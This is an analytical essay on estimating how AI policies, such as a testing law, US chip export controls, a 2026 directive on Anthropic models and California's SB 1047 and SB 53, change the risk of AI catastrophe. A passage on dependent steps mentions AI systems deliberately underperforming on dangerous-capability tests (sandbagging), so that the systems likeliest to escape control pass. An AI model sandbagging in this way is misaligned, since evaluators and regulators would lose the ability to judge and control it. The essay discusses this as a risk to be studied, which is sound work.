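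For the testing law, a government that weighs lives saved against costs should use the mean of 0.38 points, because the mean includes the rare cases where the law prevents a great deal of risk. The median of 0.1 points better describes what the law will probably achieve. The mean is easier to inflate because it depends heavily on the probability assigned to the highest baseline. If the 20% baseline has a one-in-ten chance instead of one in three, and the other two baselines share the rest equally, the mean drops to 0.20 points. Anyone who reports only a mean should state how much of it comes from the highest baseline.

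### Modelling the steps in detail

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published a much more detailed version of this arithmetic in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks the team counted 560 possible combinations and kept only the most important.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is split further into the stages of an attack.
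3. Estimate these values for a world without AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, usually benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts, in a version of the Delphi method, how each value would change if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, and calculate the risk for each draw.

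In the last step, the simulation takes all the values for each draw from a single expert, which avoids the problem with Aida and Bjorn.

The team tested its review of the baseline figures by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors in a field with decades of incidents to learn from, though the test involved only one reviewer.

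*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one kind, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. By these estimates, the AI available at the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. None of the four factors alone explained the increase across all the scenarios, and all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The human experts' ranges had longer tails for more capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

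#### From a safeguard to a law

A technical safeguard is easy to include in such a risk model. If a developer trains its AI model to refuse to write malware, one stage of the attack becomes less likely to succeed, and testers can measure by how much. A law acts earlier in the chain, by changing the chance that a developer tests the AI model, finds the dangerous ability and adds the safeguard. Each of these steps needs its own estimate.

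Suppose ten groups each attack a power grid twice a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters is then 0.02 a year. Safeguards that developers add after testing discourage two of the groups and lower the chance of success to 0.08%, so the expected number falls to 8 × 2 × 0.0008 = 0.0128, a reduction of 36%. If there is only a 50% chance that the government enforces the testing law, and developers would not add the safeguards without enforcement, the expected reduction from the law is 18%. Security specialists can estimate the 36%, but estimating the 18% also requires people who can predict how regulators and AI companies will behave. The cybersecurity experts in the SaferAI study had no reason to be good at that.

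The model's inputs would have to change too. Benchmarks measure what an AI system can do, but a testing law may change only who can use the system. There is even less evidence to draw on for biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can consult databases of past breaches, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. To estimate a law's effect, they would have to imagine such attacks both with and without the law.

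The analyst should run both versions with the same random draws for everything the law doesn't touch, record the difference each time, and express uncertainty the same way in both. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, the simulated experts had partly argued that current tools would hinder attackers. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone lowers the mean of a skewed estimate. A similar difference in ranges could make a useless law look effective.

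Time is harder to model. The SaferAI models cover a single year, while a law may last for decades, and most current risk models describe one attack against a fixed defence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that modellers could include how attackers and defenders respond to each other, but only by adding many more uncertain values. The offset consists entirely of such responses, so modellers who use a fixed model have to guess its size and enter it as an input.

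The cyber models also estimate a different outcome, average yearly damage in dollars. A law against catastrophes is concerned only with enormous events, and the SaferAI team expects its method to understate risks where a few such events cause most of the harm. It recommends modelling those risks separately.

Nobody can check the result against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might produce very different estimates of the total damage but still rank the same measure as preventing more of it. For now, ranking measures is probably the best use of such models in lawmaking. For example, they could help a legislature choose between testing before release and testing before internal use, even if nobody trusts their estimate of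 how much either would achieve.

### Errors in the chain

#### Missing routes

Analysts can only multiply the steps they have thought of. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, a small probability for all the causes they have left out, but the SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity. Leaving out causes makes the estimate of total risk too low and can make a law seem more effective than it is.

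Suppose an analyst lists routes to catastrophe that add up to 3 percentage points, and covered developers account for 1.8 of them, so the law's reach is 1.8/3 = 0.6. The analyst then takes a 5% baseline from a survey whose respondents also considered other routes. If the missing 2 points all come from actors outside the law, its actual reach is 1.8/5 = 0.36, and the estimate is too high by two-thirds.

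#### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying average values gives the right average only if the values are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking it takes a lot of work, because even ten values form 45 pairs.

For the testing law, the most important pair is probably the baseline and added safety. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5%, which averages 5%, and added safety averages 0.1, with reach and enforcement at their central values:

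| Added safety in the low-risk world | Added safety in the high-risk world | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 points |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 points |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 points |

Testing could be either more or less effective where the danger is greatest. It might achieve more because there is more to find. But developers in a high-risk world may be racing each other and have little time to fix what they find. Some AI systems might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, so the systems most likely to escape human control could be the ones that pass. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that if tests fail to reveal what models can do, the same error would affect every scenario.

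Dependence between steps also makes long chains misleading. An analyst might split enforcement into four steps: the government funds a regulator, the regulator inspects developers, the inspections find breaches, and the courts uphold the penalties. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the overall probability is 0.41. But a government that has properly funded its regulator is probably serious about the law, so the later steps are more likely once the first has happened. If the three later steps each have a probability of 0.95, the overall probability is 0.69. The analyst should therefore estimate the probability of each later step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

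#### Safety measures that firms already take

An estimate of a testing law's effect counts only the testing that would not have happened without the law. Sixteen AI developers signed voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and the EU, California and New York already have laws on severe risks from frontier models.

Suppose the risk from covered developers would be 100 units with no testing, 80 with the testing that firms and existing laws will bring about anyway, and 72 with the new law. The law then removes 8 of the 80 units, or 10%, which is the central assumption. Comparing the new law with no testing gives 28% instead, and raises the reduction before offset from 0.15 to 0.42 points. If the baseline comes from forecasters who already expected firms to test, the larger figure counts the benefit of that testing twice.

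The larger figure would be correct if firms were going to give up testing under commercial pressure and existing laws didn't stop them. So the estimate depends on a forecast of what developers would do in the coming years without the law, and their present conduct is only a rough guide to that.

The offset can cause double counting in the other direction. If the analyst has already lowered reach because some developers will move abroad, the offset shouldn't count those developers again.

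### When a law might raise the risk

The baseline, reach, enforcement and added safety are all positive, so their product is always a benefit, and the formula can give a net harm only if the offset is above 100%. Analysts who think of the offset as a modest discount will never enter such a value, so they assume from the start that the law helps.

A testing law could do harm in several ways. It might delay careful developers and let less careful ones abroad take the lead. Companies that run power grids or hospitals might trust a model too much because it passed the tests, a risk similar to Newsom's worry about a false sense of security. The tests might also produce dangerous knowledge that somebody then steals.

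Suppose there is a 60% chance that the law lowers the risk by 0.1 points, after the offset, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk instead. The expected change depends on how bad the harmful case is:

| Increase in risk if the law does harm | Expected change in risk |
|---|---|
| 0.05 points | −0.04 points |
| 0.10 points | −0.02 points |
| 0.15 points | 0 |
| 0.30 points | +0.06 points |

If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, a 40% chance of harm cuts the expected reduction by four-fifths, from 0.1 to 0.02 (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1). The expected reduction falls to zero when the harm is 1.5 times the benefit (0.6/0.4). If the chance of harm were 20%, it would fall to zero when the harm is four times the benefit.

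The law in the last row will probably reduce the risk, with a median effect of a 0.1-point reduction, but it is still a bad bet because its mean effect is an increase of 0.06 points. Supporters who say such a law will probably help and opponents who say it is too dangerous to try could both be right.

When a bill could either raise or lower the risk, making harm less likely can also help more than increasing the benefit. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, for an expected reduction of 0.02 points. Tougher tests that increase the benefit to 0.15 points would raise the expected reduction to 0.05 points. A deadline for the regulator's decision, so that careful developers don't fall behind, might instead cut the chance of harm to 20%. With the original tests, that would raise the expected reduction to 0.06 points.

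## Semiconductor export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. How this affects the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on whether the controls leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would have had, whether that puts their models further behind American ones, and whether companies or officials in the United States use the longer lead in a way that changes the risk. Researchers have estimated the loss of compute from production figures, indictments and reporting on the black market. Tests of models provide some evidence about the gap between the two countries. Estimates of how the lead would be used, and how that would affect the risk, rest only on judgement, so people who agree on how much compute China has lost can still disagree about whether the controls reduce the risk.

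### Decisions from October 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A year later it changed the definition of a restricted chip and extended the requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted buyers access to the best American models and to large clusters of chips, according to the same firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

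The Trump administration changed course several times in 2025. In April it restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had made to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. In September the administration issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended US trade blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms. It suspended that rule for a year in November, while China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium and other materials, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). That month, President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a version of its Blackwell chips. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper.

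The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms for exporting Nvidia's H200 to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials review each application individually rather than presuming denial, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The government also takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that in July a senior official told Congress "very few" H200s had gone to China. Nvidia has since stopped selling them there.

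Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips had been renting time on them in foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia. In November 2026 the department responded with a rule that requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

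Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared three measures for the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring, a relative of the usage-tracking firmware in the 2023 workshop's forecasts.
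- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment.

The length of the ban has changed with each draft. A draft in November would have made it permanent. In January, a House committee approved a ban of at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Wiblin thinks both parties would probably support stronger controls and more policing of smuggling. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats will have, so tougher measures would probably have to go into bills that a president can't easily veto. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia, which could make officials more reluctant to approve export licences even if no new law passes.

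### How much compute the controls withhold

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. The higher figure assumes that developers fully use Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't do. If the United States allowed unlimited sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, its advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

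In an earlier analysis of the B30A, IFP found that sales to China would reduce a 31-fold American advantage to less than fourfold. In the most aggressive scenario, where other American companies also sell comparable chips, China would have a 1.1-fold advantage. According to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage*, many analysts, including RAND researcher Konstantin Pilz, saw the chip as a threat to the whole American advantage.

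Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration defends the sales by saying the permitted chips are generations behind the latest technology. But a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. IFP calculates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster, and the Chinese government could subsidise the difference. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

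IFP's estimates also assume that American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. IFP expected Chinese factories to make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, far below domestic demand, so Huawei would sell everything it made even if Chinese companies could buy American chips. This assumption is plausible, but IFP also expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s if they could. Seven months later hardly any had arrived, so the decision to license H200s has barely changed China's compute so far. Washington's conditions, Beijing's import policy and Nvidia's own decisions may each explain part of this, and IFP modeled none of them in detail.

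#### Smuggled chips

Some controlled chips still reach China through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimated that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if China tried (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a higher median estimate of 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

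Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which is about as fast as the H200 but has less memory. The median is about a third of all AI compute in China.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first method estimated how many chips left legitimate suppliers by adding up the publicly alleged cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scaling up the total to allow for undetected ones. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total: an indictment over servers from the manufacturer Supermicro, and reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The second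 method estimated how many chips arrived in China by multiplying the number of black-market vendors by the volume each might sell. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both methods rely on journalists' investigations and share a few cases.

The share of smuggling that gets detected is the weakest input to the estimate. Epoch AI's median is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, 282,000 detected chips would imply about 350,000 smuggled chips at an 80% detection rate and 2.8 million at 10%. Better enforcement would reduce smuggling and make the estimate more precise. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million a year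 to enforce all its export controls.

#### Rented chips

Epoch AI's figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The November rule sets its limit at the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that pool their computing count as one. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Anyone who obeys the limit will therefore struggle to train a frontier model on rented chips.

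The amount of rented compute the new rule removes depends on what companies would have done without it. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the bureau's claim that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, but for three years companies behaved as if it hadn't. An analyst should compare the new rule with that behaviour, not with the bureau's reading of the old rule.

### Turning compute into time

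A shortage of compute delays a developer whose compute is growing. Suppose compute grows *g*-fold each year and the controls divide it by *k*. The developer then reaches any given level later by

delay in years = log *k* / log *g*

If training compute grows fivefold a year, halving it costs log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months, all else equal. The faster compute grows, the less time a given cut buys:

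| Growth in compute per year | Delay from losing half | Delay from losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 17 months |

The same formula can convert IFP's scenarios, at fivefold growth. The delays are calculations for illustration and are not IFP's own.

| Sales that the controls prevent | US advantage without sales | US advantage with sales | Delay |
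|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 8-bit calculation | 21 times | 4.0 to 1.3 times | 1.0 to 1.7 years |
| H200, 4-bit calculation | 49 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times | 1.2 to 2.0 years |
| B30A, main estimate | 31 times | Under 4 times | At least 1.3 years |
| B30A and similar chips, most aggressive | 31 times | China 1.1 times ahead | 2.2 years |

These delays are probably too long. They are based on one year's new chips, but developers also use the chips they already have, so total compute changes by a smaller factor. Part of the shift in some scenarios comes from American buyers getting fewer chips, which doesn't speed China up. IFP's comparison case has no smuggling, while its H200 scenarios include some, so the sales account for only part of the difference.

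The effect of the AI Overwatch Act also depends on what Trump would do without it. He has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwells, and as long as he holds to that, a legal ban withholds no additional chips. If there were a 30% chance that he would otherwise change his mind while the ban was in force, the ban's expected effect would be 30% of the delay in the B30A rows, or roughly five to eight months before applying the corrections above.

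Smuggling can be converted too. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | Time gained by smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 1.6 months |
| 660,000 | 35% | 3.3 months |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 6.3 months |

The 880,000 licensed chips would have had a similar effect. If they had all been H200s and had all arrived, they would have raised China's stock at the end of 2025 by almost half, equivalent to about three months.

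Limits on chipmaking equipment act more slowly, by reducing growth in compute. If Chinese compute grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the delay would lengthen by about 1.7 months every year. The delay would take three years to match the one caused by losing half of all compute at once, but it would keep growing after that.

### Why Chinese models are closer than the chips suggest

Chinese models are less far behind than these calculations predict. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, they trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. China had far fewer chips over that period. Smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, so at the end of 2025 the rest of the world had about 11 times as much compute as China. At fivefold annual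 growth, an 11-fold shortage would put China 18 months behind.

Efficiency gains explain much of the difference. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, and Chinese developers find or copy these methods too. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, fivefold growth in compute has the effect of 15-fold growth. Halving a developer's compute then delays it by log 2 / log 15 = 0.26 years, or three months instead of five. The 11-fold shortage causes a delay of about 11 months.

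Copying may explain some of the rest. A developer can train a model on a better model's answers, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities independently. It can also steal the better model. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, which would give it more extensive access to them than the US government has. Export controls on chips don't prevent such theft, although a country with few chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model.

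The count also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers instead of training. The comparison is also rough because "the rest of the world" includes countries other than the United States, and a country's stock of chips is larger than what one developer uses for a training run. Still, if the lag is seven months instead of 18 and the setback shrinks in proportion, losing half of its compute would set China back about two months instead of five.

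None of this measures the effect of the controls, which is the difference between the seven-month gap with controls in place and the gap that would exist without them. Nobody can observe that second gap, and American developers were already ahead before October 2022. The best evidence that chips matter at all is that Chinese developers mostly went to the trouble of obtaining American chips when they were free to use domestic ones. According to CNAS, of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, just two used Chinese chips.

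### What the leader does with its lead

A lead in AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe if developers used it to be more cautious. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues for denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, so that democracies have time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team in a race has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team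 doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of a good result. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*

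So the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/*e* without tempting the second team to cut corners and pass it. Some invented values show what this means for export controls:

| Situation | Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls lengthen the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| They also raise enmity by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
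| They double enmity | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

Controls help in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution, so a longer lead doesn't reduce the risk further. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger. Information can increase it too, because teams on average take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are.

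The model shows how a lead could improve safety, but it assumes that the leader understands the danger and wants to avoid it. It also treats each competitor as a single team. If several American developers are racing each other, the front-runner can be only as cautious as its lead over the next American company allows, and that lead may be very small. Chip controls on China don't widen it. They would help only if the American government or the companies themselves first agreed on a joint slowdown, because the controls would then give them less reason to fear that China would pass them.

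So far there is little sign of such a plan. Wiblin says the companies are begging for more time to test their models, but he sees no congressional supermajority for rules that would give them that time, and he describes Trump as strongly against slowing the frontier. Officials also justify the controls mainly as a way to keep the lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". IFP lists the benefits of more compute as better models, more American AI companies and more computing power to run AI systems, including systems that do AI research. If developers used a lead for these purposes, the controls could speed up AI progress without making the world more careful.

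An American lead could lower the risk even without extra caution if it kept dangerous models in fewer hands. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Delaying such a model by a few months delays everyone who would misuse it. The benefit lasts only if defenders use those months well, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities already found with American models.

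### How the controls could raise the risk

Controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in 2025 for this reason, though his company also loses sales because of them. Others reply that China would promote its own chips whatever the United States sold. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* argues that Beijing sees dependence on American chips as a weakness and will make sure that Huawei's chips sell out. China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale, which supports this reply. But the restrictions also weaken the case against selling, because permission to sell adds little to Chinese compute if Beijing keeps the chips out.

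Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* argues that the effect of export controls depends on how soon AI transforms the world. The American advantage in compute could be decisive if that takes five years, but if it takes another decade or more, the controls might mostly have sped up the Chinese chip industry. Suppose controls halve Chinese compute at once but stimulate domestic production, so that compute grows 5.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. China would make up the loss in about seven years and then have more compute than it would have had without the controls. With sixfold growth, catching up would take less than four years. The estimated effect of the controls on the probability of catastrophe could therefore have opposite signs for 2030 and 2050.

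Controls may also sharpen the rivalry, which corresponds to an increase in enmity in the race model. A Chinese government that believes the United States is trying to hold it down permanently may invest more, accept more risk and distrust proposals for joint limits on AI. Wiblin thinks instead that stronger controls would improve the American negotiating position if the United States ever wanted a treaty. The 2025 exchange over the Affiliates Rule and rare earths fits both views. Each side restricted something the other needed and then relaxed the restriction, so controls can be traded, but they also invite retaliation. A deal about materials is weak evidence about a deal on the most powerful AI systems, because the latter would require each government to verify what the other was building.

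### A worked estimate

Take the invented 5% baseline from earlier, with 2 points from misuse, 2 from loss of control and 1 from conflict. Suppose the controls lengthen the American lead by three months. If developers spend the extra time on safety, each month removes 3% of the loss-of-control risk, for a total of 0.18 points. Keeping dangerous models in fewer hands removes 2% of the misuse risk, or 0.04 points. Sharper rivalry raises the risk of conflict. The net effect in percentage points then depends on two inputs that nobody has measured:

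| Chance that developers spend the lead on safety | Conflict risk rises by 5% | Conflict risk rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.035 | +0.115 |
| 75% | −0.125 | +0.025 |

Better data on chips would improve the three-month estimate but would probably not settle the sign of the effect. If the lead were twice as long and the benefits doubled, the top row would become −0.12 and +0.03, which still differ in sign. Research on how governments and companies behave when they are ahead would be more useful than another estimate of smuggling, but it would be harder, and there are few historical cases like the early American lead in nuclear weapons.

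The table also shows how one policy could make another more valuable. In this example, a law that made developers pause for safety tests would raise the chance that they use the lead from 25% to 75%. That would improve the effect of the controls by 0.09 points in either column, in addition to the law's own effect. A forecaster who expects no such law should therefore estimate a much smaller effect from the controls.

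### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. Its directive suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had also covered advanced models.

A control on access stops people from using a dangerous model the day it takes effect, without first having to reduce a rival's compute, slow its training and wait for a lead to develop. It also makes the model harder to copy, because a foreign developer that can't query it can't train another model on its answers. But the directive covered allies as well as rivals, so a British team looking for weaknesses in a hospital network would lose access along with a criminal group looking for the same weaknesses.

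Suppose misuse of the two models would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk over a year, and foreign users account for 60% of that. If the directive stops half of those users, because the rest have American accomplices or stolen accounts, it lowers the risk by 0.015 points. But if it also blocks foreign defenders who would have used the models to prevent 0.01 points of risk from other causes, two-thirds of that benefit is lost. A directive that exempted vetted defenders would keep more of the benefit.

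In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed two days before the directive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The directive didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. But it shows that a government can intervene within days using existing powers, so estimates of what would happen without a new law on frontier models should include some chance of similar emergency orders.

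Neither kind of export control stops someone who has already stolen a model's weights from using them. Wiblin would address this with a law requiring companies to secure their models against theft before they train more powerful ones.

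## California's SB 1047, its veto and the laws that followed

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models by statute nearly two years before the federal government restricted Anthropic's models by directive. In August 2024 SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

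Some of the bill's duties have since become law in California or elsewhere, usually in a weaker form. The veto could therefore have changed the risk of catastrophe by delaying some protection and by changing the politics of later bills. The effect of the delay is probably small. The political effect could be larger, and could have raised or lowered the risk.

### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied its duties to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The duties would also have applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with enough compute and at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold.

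Under the bill, before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and put senior staff in charge of following it. Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

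SB 1047 would have required developers to have independent auditors check their compliance every year from 1 January 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Employees and contractors could have taken concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the bill would have banned retaliation against them. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model.

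The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

Developers had a lot of freedom in how they met these duties. A supporter writing on the blog thezvi said the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Such a law adds little safety at a company that already follows a good policy, but more at one that would otherwise cut corners, especially since a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of its competitors.

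### Why Newsom vetoed it

Besides worrying about a false sense of security, Newsom objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even when they performed "the most basic functions". He wanted rules that depended on whether an AI system is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. That approach is sensible for hiring software or medical tools but works less well for preventing catastrophes, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its users ask it to draft emails.

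Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also announced a working group to propose new rules. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 in an op-ed. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

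Anyone estimating the veto's effect in September 2024 should therefore have expected a fair chance of a narrower law within a year or two.

### Which duties came back

Newsom signed the narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, the day SB 1047's audits would have begun. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

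| Duty in SB 1047 | What returned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Published "frontier AI framework" (SB 53) | In force January 2026 |
| Risk assessment before release | Published summary of any risk assessments, at release (SB 53) | In force January 2026 |
| No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Nothing in SB 53 | |
| Ability to shut models down | Nothing in SB 53 | |
| Yearly independent audits from January 2026 | Third-party safety auditors (Illinois SB 315) | Passed in 2026 |
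| Incident reports within 72 hours | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for a narrower set of incidents (SB 53) | In force January 2026 |
| Whistleblower protection, including contractors | Protection for employees who manage the risk of critical incidents (SB 53) | In force January 2026 |
| Penalties of up to 10% or 30% of training compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation (SB 53) | In force January 2026 |
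| Customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Nothing in SB 53 | |

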